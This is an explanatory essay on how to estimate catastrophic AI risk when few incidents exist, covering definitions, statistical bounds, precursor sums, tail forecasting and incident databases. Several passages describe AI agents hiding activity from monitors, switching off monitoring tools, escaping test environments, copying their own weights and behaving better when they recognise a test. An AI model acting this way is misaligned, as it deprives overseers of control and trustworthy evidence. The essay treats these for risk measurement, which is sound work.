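# Measuring catastrophic AI risks when few incidents have occurred

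## What is being measured, and why counting catastrophes is not enough

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, or help people cause it. Developers, governments and researchers now try to monitor this risk, mostly for general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer biology questions and hold a conversation, among many other tasks. No such catastrophe has happened, so they cannot measure the risk in the usual way, by counting past cases.

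A road-safety agency can divide deaths by distance driven, compare the rate from year to year, and check whether a new speed limit made a difference. This method doesn't work for AI-enabled pandemics. None has occurred so far, and that could be true whether the risk was growing or shrinking. Waiting for incidents to count is also a poor plan, because the first one might be a catastrophe.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The same problem arises with terrorism, and the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026)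 proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

So monitors look for evidence of smaller incidents, or of things that would come before a catastrophe. How useful that evidence is depends on how they define "risk" and "catastrophe", and the definitions vary more than one might expect.

### Four risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four "systemic" risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European code and a new Californian law. The framework briefly defines all four risks (OpenAI, 2026).

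Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, either by reducing the skill attackers need or by helping skilled attackers do more damage. In one path to mass harm, a model finds an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals and power companies use, and writes code to exploit it. A small group then uses the code to attack hundreds of sites in the same week, and people die because treatment and electricity fail.

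Developers test biological misuse more than any other part of the CBRN group. OpenAI puts biological tests first because the potential severity is higher. It also points out that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside classified settings. In the path that Chin sketches, a malicious person develops a weapon with help from a model that supplies the expertise they lack, and the release of the agent causes mass injury and death.

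Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Definitions differ widely in scope and timescale, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading outcomes by severity and persistence as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. In this framework, the trigger can be misalignment, where the model pursues aims its makers did not intend, or a malfunction. In one plausible scenario, an agent with broad access to a company's computers hides some of its activity from the monitoring system, acquires money and computing power, and spreads into services that people depend on. By the time anyone notices, they can't switch it off without switching off those services too.

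Manipulation is the strategic distortion of human behaviour, such as through influence operations or election interference. An automated campaign could hold millions of tailored conversations, persuade much of a country that an election was stolen, and so set off mass violence or help someone seize power. This path to harm is the longest of the four because it depends on what a great many people decide to do.

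Institutions have also been less consistent about manipulation than about any other risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assessing its models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate, and some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the draft European code had made tests for disinformation voluntary (Fortune, 2025). The European code now lists manipulation, as does OpenAI's 2026 framework. But OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory", sets no severity tiers for this risk, and argues that monitoring after release suits it better than testing before release. The Californian law omits manipulation. Evidence on manipulation is therefore likely to be thinner than evidence on cyber offence or biology, but this doesn't indicate that the risk is small.

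### How bad is "catastrophic"?

California's *SB 53* (2025) sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines one as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft required more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The lower number seems to be becoming more common. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted uses the same two thresholds, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a report from October 2026, when Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law.

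OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rulebook, sets a much higher threshold for harm than the law that OpenAI must also follow. It covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT expert study, sets the bar higher still, at least in deaths. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 5 meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Its public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,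 lists ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

| Definition | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident involving a CBRN weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or escape from control |
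| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm also qualifies |
| Chin | Several million killed | No figure | Severe disruption of the global social and political order also qualifies |

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on the definition, as three hypothetical cases show. If a model gave expert help to a group that released a pathogen and 200 people died, the event would meet the Californian definition but fall far short of the MIT panel's. If criminals used an AI tool, directing it at every step, and caused $150 billion in losses, the MIT definition would easily cover it. The Californian one would not, because its clause on cyberattacks applies only where the model acts without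 meaningful human oversight. If AI-driven propaganda brought about lasting authoritarian rule across the world without causing deaths or financial losses, the MIT and Chin definitions would cover it and the other two would not.

The definitions also differ in how they trade money against lives. California's thresholds are $1 billion or 50 victims, which works out to $20 million per victim. The MIT scale's are $100 billion or 1 million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death, so a financial shock reaches its top level much more easily than a death toll does. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent (they suggest authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths) and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. Two experts who agreed about everything that might happen could still give different numbers if one was thinking of deaths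 and the other of financial losses. The levels as printed in the paper also leave a gap between "severe" financial loss, which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which begins above $100 billion.

A probability of catastrophe is close to meaningless without a definition of catastrophe. The MIT panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, whereas forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the stricter definition. That is surely part of the reason, but the tournaments also asked different people different questions.

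### From capability to harm

A model's ability to explain how to grow a virus does not hurt anyone by itself. Several things have to go wrong before that ability leads to deaths. The same knowledge also serves medical research, which is why Chin places capability at the start of the path, before the event (someone releases a biological agent) and the consequence (people die).

For misuse of a model to cause a catastrophe, someone who intends harm must get access to the model, through an ordinary account, weights that the developer published, or theft, and must act on that intent. The safeguards must fail, including the model's training to refuse, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of accounts. The model's help must make the difference in an attempt that would otherwise have failed. Defenders, such as the engineers who patch software or the doctors who contain an outbreak,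 must then respond too slowly.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of this path. Tests of models provide evidence about capability, and attempts by friendly attackers to break through a model's protections provide evidence about safeguards. Experiments with human participants measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Investigations by developers and police show who has access, what they intend and how far they get; Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses that found criminals and state-associated groups already using AI in cyber operations. Incident counts cover the end of the path, where harm has occurred. Expert estimates and risk models are meant to cover the whole path, so they have to draw on the other kinds of evidence.

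The probability of a whole path to catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. If any one step is very unlikely, the whole path is unlikely, however alarming the other steps look. But a high score at one step is not enough to show that the whole path is likely. OpenAI builds this asymmetry into its tests, which it describes as measuring proxies. Some results can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not establish that it has.

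The path to harm is different for loss of control, since there may be no malicious person involved. The model's own propensity takes the place of intent, and access refers to what the model can reach. Stix and colleagues separate the capabilities and propensities inside a model from three conditions outside it: the context in which people deploy it, its affordances (roughly, the tools and actions open to it) and its permissions. They favour working on the outside conditions because developers and deployers can change those today.

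The distinction between capability and propensity matters beyond that framework. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, while propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. For example, a model shows a capability if it inserts a hidden flaw into software on request and gets it past an expert reviewer, and a propensity if it does so unasked during routine work. Propensity is much harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

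### What monitors count

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to actual harm, such as a company losing money to a caller who cloned its director's voice. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as a chatbot giving out dangerous laboratory instructions until its developer notices and fixes it. These terms are not always used this way. Chin, following safety engineering, applies "hazard" to the capability itself. Under California law, a "critical safety incident" can occur without any injury. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

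A precursor is an event or behaviour that would form one step of a catastrophe but stopped short of it. The AI agents that escaped their developers' control in 2026, which CNA says made security a hot topic, are precursors of a larger loss of control. Escapes that damaged someone's systems are also incidents, so a careless tally will count them twice. A near miss is a precursor that came close to catastrophe, for example when police arrest a group that has already made a pathogen with a model's help and is days from releasing it.

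Indicators do not require any event to occur. An indicator is a quantity that people track over time because they think it moves with a risk they cannot observe. One example is the length of programming task that AI agents complete reliably, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. Bengio and colleagues put it at about half an hour in their February 2026 report, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Such a number is easy to update, but it does not directly measure harm and is useful only if the assumed link to the risk holds.

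Turning a count of events into a rate requires a denominator, the amount of use or exposure. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the same report. If reports of AI-assisted fraud double while the number of users doubles, the rate per user has not changed, even though the total harm has. For most of these harms, nobody has good figures for either the number of events or the amount of exposure.

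### Who does the monitoring

Incident databases gather and sort reports of harm, largely from the news. Research institutes and universities design tests, run experiments and survey experts, as the MIT group did. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluate models and inform policy. Developers test their own models before release, look for misuse afterwards, and hold most of the data on how people use the models. Curating platforms select and display figures from all of these sources.

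California is adding an official count of AI safety incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the law exempts the underlying reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn roughly how many incidents there were but little about how close any of them came to catastrophe.

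## What can be inferred from events that have not happened

A period without AI catastrophes is evidence that they are not frequent. If AI systems were causing one every month, people would know by now. Statisticians use a short calculation to find which rates such a period rules out, and doctors use the same calculation when a new operation has not yet caused a serious complication.

### The rule of three

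Suppose that n patients have the same operation, and that each has a probability p of dying from it, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them survive is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would take a lot of luck, so the usual practice is to rule out every value of p that gives the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

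Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound is p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommend it for samples of more than 30. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* opens with a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds, without heart monitors, and has no cardiac arrests in six months. By the rule of three, the risk of cardiac arrest for such patients could still be as high as 3%.

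For general-purpose AI, a convenient starting point is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives nearly four years without a catastrophe. Four years are too few to treat each year as a trial, so it's safer to model catastrophes as events that can happen at any time, at an average rate of λ per year (a Poisson process). The probability of none in t years is then e^(−λt). Setting e^(−4λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.75. At the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore consistent with AI causing a catastrophe every 16 months on average. Lowering this upper limit on the rate to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

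Counting uses instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion a day, four years without a catastrophe give about 1.5 trillion queries and an upper bound of about 2 in a trillion per query. Multiplying that by the 365 billion queries in a year gives the same upper bound as before, 0.75 catastrophes a year.

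The record also does little to settle disagreements. A pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10%, the level that the MIT panel met or exceeded for most of its risks, and an optimist might put it at 0.35%, the top of the range from the forecasting tournaments. If the risk is constant over time, the pessimist would have given four years without a catastrophe a probability of about 92%, and the optimist 99.7%. Someone who initially trusted them equally should now favour the optimist at odds of 52 to 48.

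### The prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analysis avoids the arbitrary 5% cut-off, but it needs a prior, which is a judgement about which rates are plausible, made before looking at the record. For example, two analysts, Alice and Bob, might both use the Poisson model with an exponential prior, in which low rates are more likely than high ones. Alice's prior has a mean of one catastrophe in 10 years, while Bob's has a mean of one in 1,000 years.

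Alice's prior counts as 10 earlier years of observation and Bob's as 1,000. With priors of this shape, each analyst updates by adding the four years without a catastrophe to that total. Alice's estimate falls from 1/10 to 1/14 a year, and Bob's from 1/1,000 to 1/1,004. Alice now puts the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next five years at 26%, and Bob puts it at 0.5%. Their estimates of the yearly rate differed by a factor of 100 at the start and still differ by a factor of 72 after both analysts have seen all the available data.

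Several priors are called "noninformative" because they are meant to represent knowing nothing, but they give different results, so the choice of prior still matters. After four years without an event, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average rate of 0.25 events a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.125. A prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely gives no usable answer until at least one event has occurred. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this criticism in general terms and recommends a prior that reflects what the analyst knows.

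The same paper warns against using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate, because it can cause errors in later calculations. A government that planned around 0.75 catastrophes a year would expect three in the next four years. It would probably spend money on the wrong things and lose credibility when the catastrophes didn't happen.

For AI, then, nearly all of the information has to enter through the prior, that is, from something other than the count of catastrophes.

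### Why even this is too generous

AI systems and their uses kept changing over the past four years, but these calculations treat that period as repeated trials of the same thing. Developers release new models every few weeks and connect them to more tools, and people give them more to do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its developers keep retraining it, so the standard calculation of mean time between failures doesn't apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific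 consensus to the same pace of change.

The upper bound on today's rate of catastrophe can change a lot if the rate has not been constant. Suppose that it has doubled every year. The past four years then provide only as much evidence as 1.35 years at today's rate. The upper bound rises from 0.75 to 2.2 a year, and the coming year carries more risk than the previous four combined. With a doubling time of four months, the bound would be above 6. Better safeguards could also have lowered the rate, in which case the original bound is too high.

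The absence of past catastrophes is harder to interpret when the catastrophe would kill everyone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recount how physicists argued that particle colliders were safe because natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom objected in 2005 that observers can only exist on planets that survived, so they would see a clean record even if such disasters were common. This problem doesn't affect catastrophes on the scale of California's definition, because a disaster that killed 50 people would leave many others to observe it.

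Averages can also mislead, because in a heavy-tailed distribution a few very large events account for much of the total loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 in every 1,000 AI incidents cost $1 million and the other one costs $10 billion. The true average loss is about $11 million. A monitor who has recorded 200 incidents has an 82% chance of having seen none of the large ones, and would then report an average of $1 million with great confidence, because every recorded incident cost that amount. If losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the average never converges to a stable value, however many incidents the monitor records. Nobody has enough data on AI losses to say how heavy their tail is.

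### Precursors

The nuclear industry has also had few disasters from which to estimate risk. Accidents that damage a reactor core are very rare, but pumps, valves and backup generators fail fairly often. In the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate how close each of these failures came to causing an accident. They enter the failures that happened into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would have failed as well.

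To turn such events into an estimate of risk, analysts multiply the frequency of each type of precursor, f, by the probability that it goes on to disaster, q, and add up the results:

catastrophes per year ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Here is how it might look for loss of control. Every number in the table is invented.

| Precursor | Times a year | Chance of going on to catastrophe | Catastrophes a year |
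|---|---|---|---|
| An agent switches off a monitoring tool, and staff notice within a day | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| An agent breaks out of a test environment and reaches outside systems | 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| An agent copies its own weights to a server that its developer does not control | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | 0.0018 |

The total estimated rate is about one catastrophe every 560 years. Four years without a catastrophe could not have produced this estimate. More than half of the rate comes from the rarest precursor. Someone who only added up the precursor events would have got 26.5 a year and concluded that switched-off monitors were the main problem.

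The frequencies can be estimated much better than the chances of going on to catastrophe, because the events can be counted, at least in principle, but none has yet led to a catastrophe. If a monitor observes six break-outs in a year, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 2 to 13, which is wide but tolerable. Raising the last of the chances from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 multiplies the total by six, and it's hard to see what evidence would rule out the higher figure.

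Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of failure from plant diagrams and long records of how often components fail. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that experts give estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their reasoning, because nobody knows enough to justify precise figures. They also adapt the nuclear method in other ways, because an AI system may find a path to failure that no analyst put in the diagram, and the total risk estimate would then omit the risk from that path.

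The calculation usually also assumes that defences fail for separate reasons. Three monitoring systems that each miss 1 escape in 10 will together miss 1 in 1,000 if their mistakes are unrelated. If all three use similar models with the same blind spot, they may together miss 1 in 10. Nuclear analysts also worry about common causes, such as a flood that disables every generator in a basement. Unlike a flood, an AI system that is trying to avoid detection might search for a weakness that the defences share.

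Two counting problems could distort the sum even if every probability were right. An agent that breaks out and then copies its weights fits in two rows, so to avoid double counting, the analyst has to record it only at the furthest point it reached. The number of recorded precursors also rises when developers look harder for them. If recorded break-outs rose from 6 to 12, the agents might have become more dangerous, there might be more of them, or monitoring might have improved.

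Despite these limitations, part of a precursor analysis can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe, which is not true of a direct estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. If a model of loss of control predicted six break-outs next year and forty occurred, its author would have to revise it.

### Extrapolating from the tail

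Another remedy is to study a model's near-failures in testing. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open models, without using any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model that refuses a question once may therefore still have a small chance of answering it, and repeated sampling can measure that chance.

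*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting failures that a test is too small to contain. The method uses each query's "elicitation probability", which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send 100,000. The aim is to use the elicitation probabilities measured in the test to forecast the highest one among the 100,000 queries.

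As an invented example, suppose that 1% of the test queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing instructions for a poison, and that 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, although no query in the test came near that probability.

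Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the pattern becomes a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard shapes, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel shape.

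The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

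The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

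Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't quite what anyone cares about. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key ingredient appeared anywhere. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also forecast whether unusual instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The average error was only 0.05 in probability, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model might behave differently in open-ended use.

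In these experiments, the deployment was at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas real deployments can be a million times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, and it may, but they had no way to check.

### Do small failures and disasters share a cause?

The forecasts also assumed that users would send more queries than the test contained, but of the same kinds. The most serious objection to both remedies applies here, because small failures and disasters may have different causes. If they do, studying small failures closely will produce a precise estimate that does not measure the risk of disaster.

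In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts labeled "toxic". They measured risk as the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they chose as an illustration, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

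The forecast's errors can be explained mathematically. Some of the error is noise, which tends to push the forecast too high when the line uses only the top ten scores. More comes from the shape of the tail, since the line will be too low if the true tail is heavier than the method assumes. The worst underestimates can arise when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test missed. This case was studied with a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult attacks, but 0.32% were much stronger ones that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, so the line described only the moderately difficult ones, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one strong attack.

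If the ordinary inputs carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But retraining can make a model more predictable without making it safer. When they left out a safeguard in the training, the forecast improved while the worst leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

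The eleven failures show that extrapolation can underestimate risk, even on ordinary user data. They don't quite refute the method, because offensive words are very different from mass casualties and the prompts came from a single dataset. I expect extrapolation to work best for many similar requests, such as thousands of amateurs asking for the same recipe, and worst for a skilled attacker who invents a new approach.

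Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Any such probability therefore applies only to the population of prompts it was measured on. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to them. It describes the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

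Jones and colleagues forecast harmful answers rather than catastrophes, so their result is best understood as a frequency to use in the precursor sum. The sum also requires an estimate of the probability that such an answer leads to mass harm.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Suppose that an analyst does all of this carefully and arrives at a probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should believe it. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the analyst's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Writing X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed", the full probability is

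P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

In the paper's example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The analyst's own figure is one in a billion, a thousand times smaller, so it has almost no effect on the total.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error can be in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction of lithium-7 out of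 their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

An unsound argument can generally overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. One objection to the argument is that it would also give us reason to fear dropping a pencil, since nobody can be certain that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two worries cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument and find that, even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

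The correction matters much less when the estimate is already high, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so the correction changes them little. It has a large effect when a developer claims that a model is extremely safe. If a company put the yearly risk at one in 10 million, with a 1% chance that its reasoning was flawed and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it was, the corrected risk would be about one in 100,000.

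Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments to reduce the chance of error. If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if both arguments rely on the same test results, and the model behaved well because it recognised the test, then both are flawed.

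## Incident counts from news reports and public posts

The precursor method requires an estimate of how often the smaller events happen, and news reports and public posts are an obvious source. Three databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries), and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. A fourth project, the Loss of Control Observatory, searches the social network X for posts in which people show an AI system deceiving or disobeying them.

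### How a news story becomes an entry

TIME reporter Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors file all reports of the same event under one incident number. By 21 September 2026, the numbers on the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports, or nearly five reports per incident. The database also includes near harms, so some of its incidents hurt nobody.

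An incident's number shows when an editor added it, which can be long after the event. Two of the five entries on the front page that day were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to follow women. Local television had reported one of these cases in October 2022.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular summary of additions to the database, Atherton (2026) explains how such clusters arise. This edition covers the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press, and then to look through older cases that nobody outside the country had noticed. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

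The same warning applies to the database's growth. Booth reported that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, editors added about 30 incidents a month in June and July 2025. A year later they were adding about 50 a month. Some of that increase probably reflects more harm, but some reflects searches like the one in Kosovo.

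The OECD's monitor relies much more on software. A service called Event Registry supplies news articles, and a language model summarises them and classifies each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor then groups articles about the same event into one entry. In mid-2026 the OECD page showed about 18,712 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The top entry, about students cheating with smart glasses, was dated 31 October 2026, which was still in the future.

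MIT's *How is AI harming us?* explains that its tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database, 1,600 incidents so far, and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. If the database grows because an editor has added a batch of old cases, MIT's charts will rise too. The two sources therefore aren't independent evidence of a trend, because both rely on the same news reports.

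### How much of this concerns catastrophe?

Atherton sorted his 148 incidents into ten groups. The largest was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents. Political influence had 25. Another 19 were errors in formal records, such as lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot had invented, and 18 involved robots or vehicles. A group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse had 11. No group was for biological misuse.

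If both of the last two groups count as relevant to the four catastrophic risks, the share is 36 of 148, or 24%. That is generous, since the influence group includes two cases in which a chatbot wrongly told people that a genuine war photograph or video was something else. The agent group includes a criminal's AI-assisted break-in to a company's cloud account for extortion, which bears directly on cyber offence, but it also includes a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden text meant to sway the court's AI tool. Without the Kosovo entries, the share falls to 22 of 134, or 16%.

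MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the whole database, shows a similar pattern. Most incidents it attributes to malicious actors in the last three years are frauds, scams or targeted attacks on individuals, and very few are cyberattacks. In the category for failures of AI systems themselves, the vast majority of incidents involve systems that were not capable or robust enough. In the tracker, systems that generate images, voices and video now account for about half of all reported incidents. The news site Cybernews counted 179 deepfake cases among 346 incidents in 2025 (cited in TechRound, 2026).

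MIT uses the risk levels in the EU's AI Act to class 35% of incidents as "high risk" and 3% as "unacceptable". These are legal categories that depend largely on what a system is for, so they are less relevant to catastrophe than their names suggest. A biased hiring tool, for example, can be high-risk under the Act without any prospect of mass casualties.

The mixture of incidents also reflects what newspapers print. Someone who loses their savings to a fake video of a politician makes a good local story and has good reason to warn others, while a company that loses data to a hacker has good reason to keep quiet and may never learn whether the hacker used AI. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in reporting. It also notes that The Guardian covered its earlier analysis of deepfake fraud, so the database influences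 the news too.

Even a perfect count would weigh every incident equally. Incident 1477 is about scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a couple to pay a fake vet's bill. Incident 1492 is about a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly involved. If harm from AI is heavy-tailed, with a few incidents causing most of it, harm could grow much faster or slower than the total number of incidents.

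### Three entries in the OECD monitor

In late August 2026, newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July. The OECD's monitor turned this coverage into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, and labelled it an incident. Counting entries would therefore treat more than 300 incidents as one.

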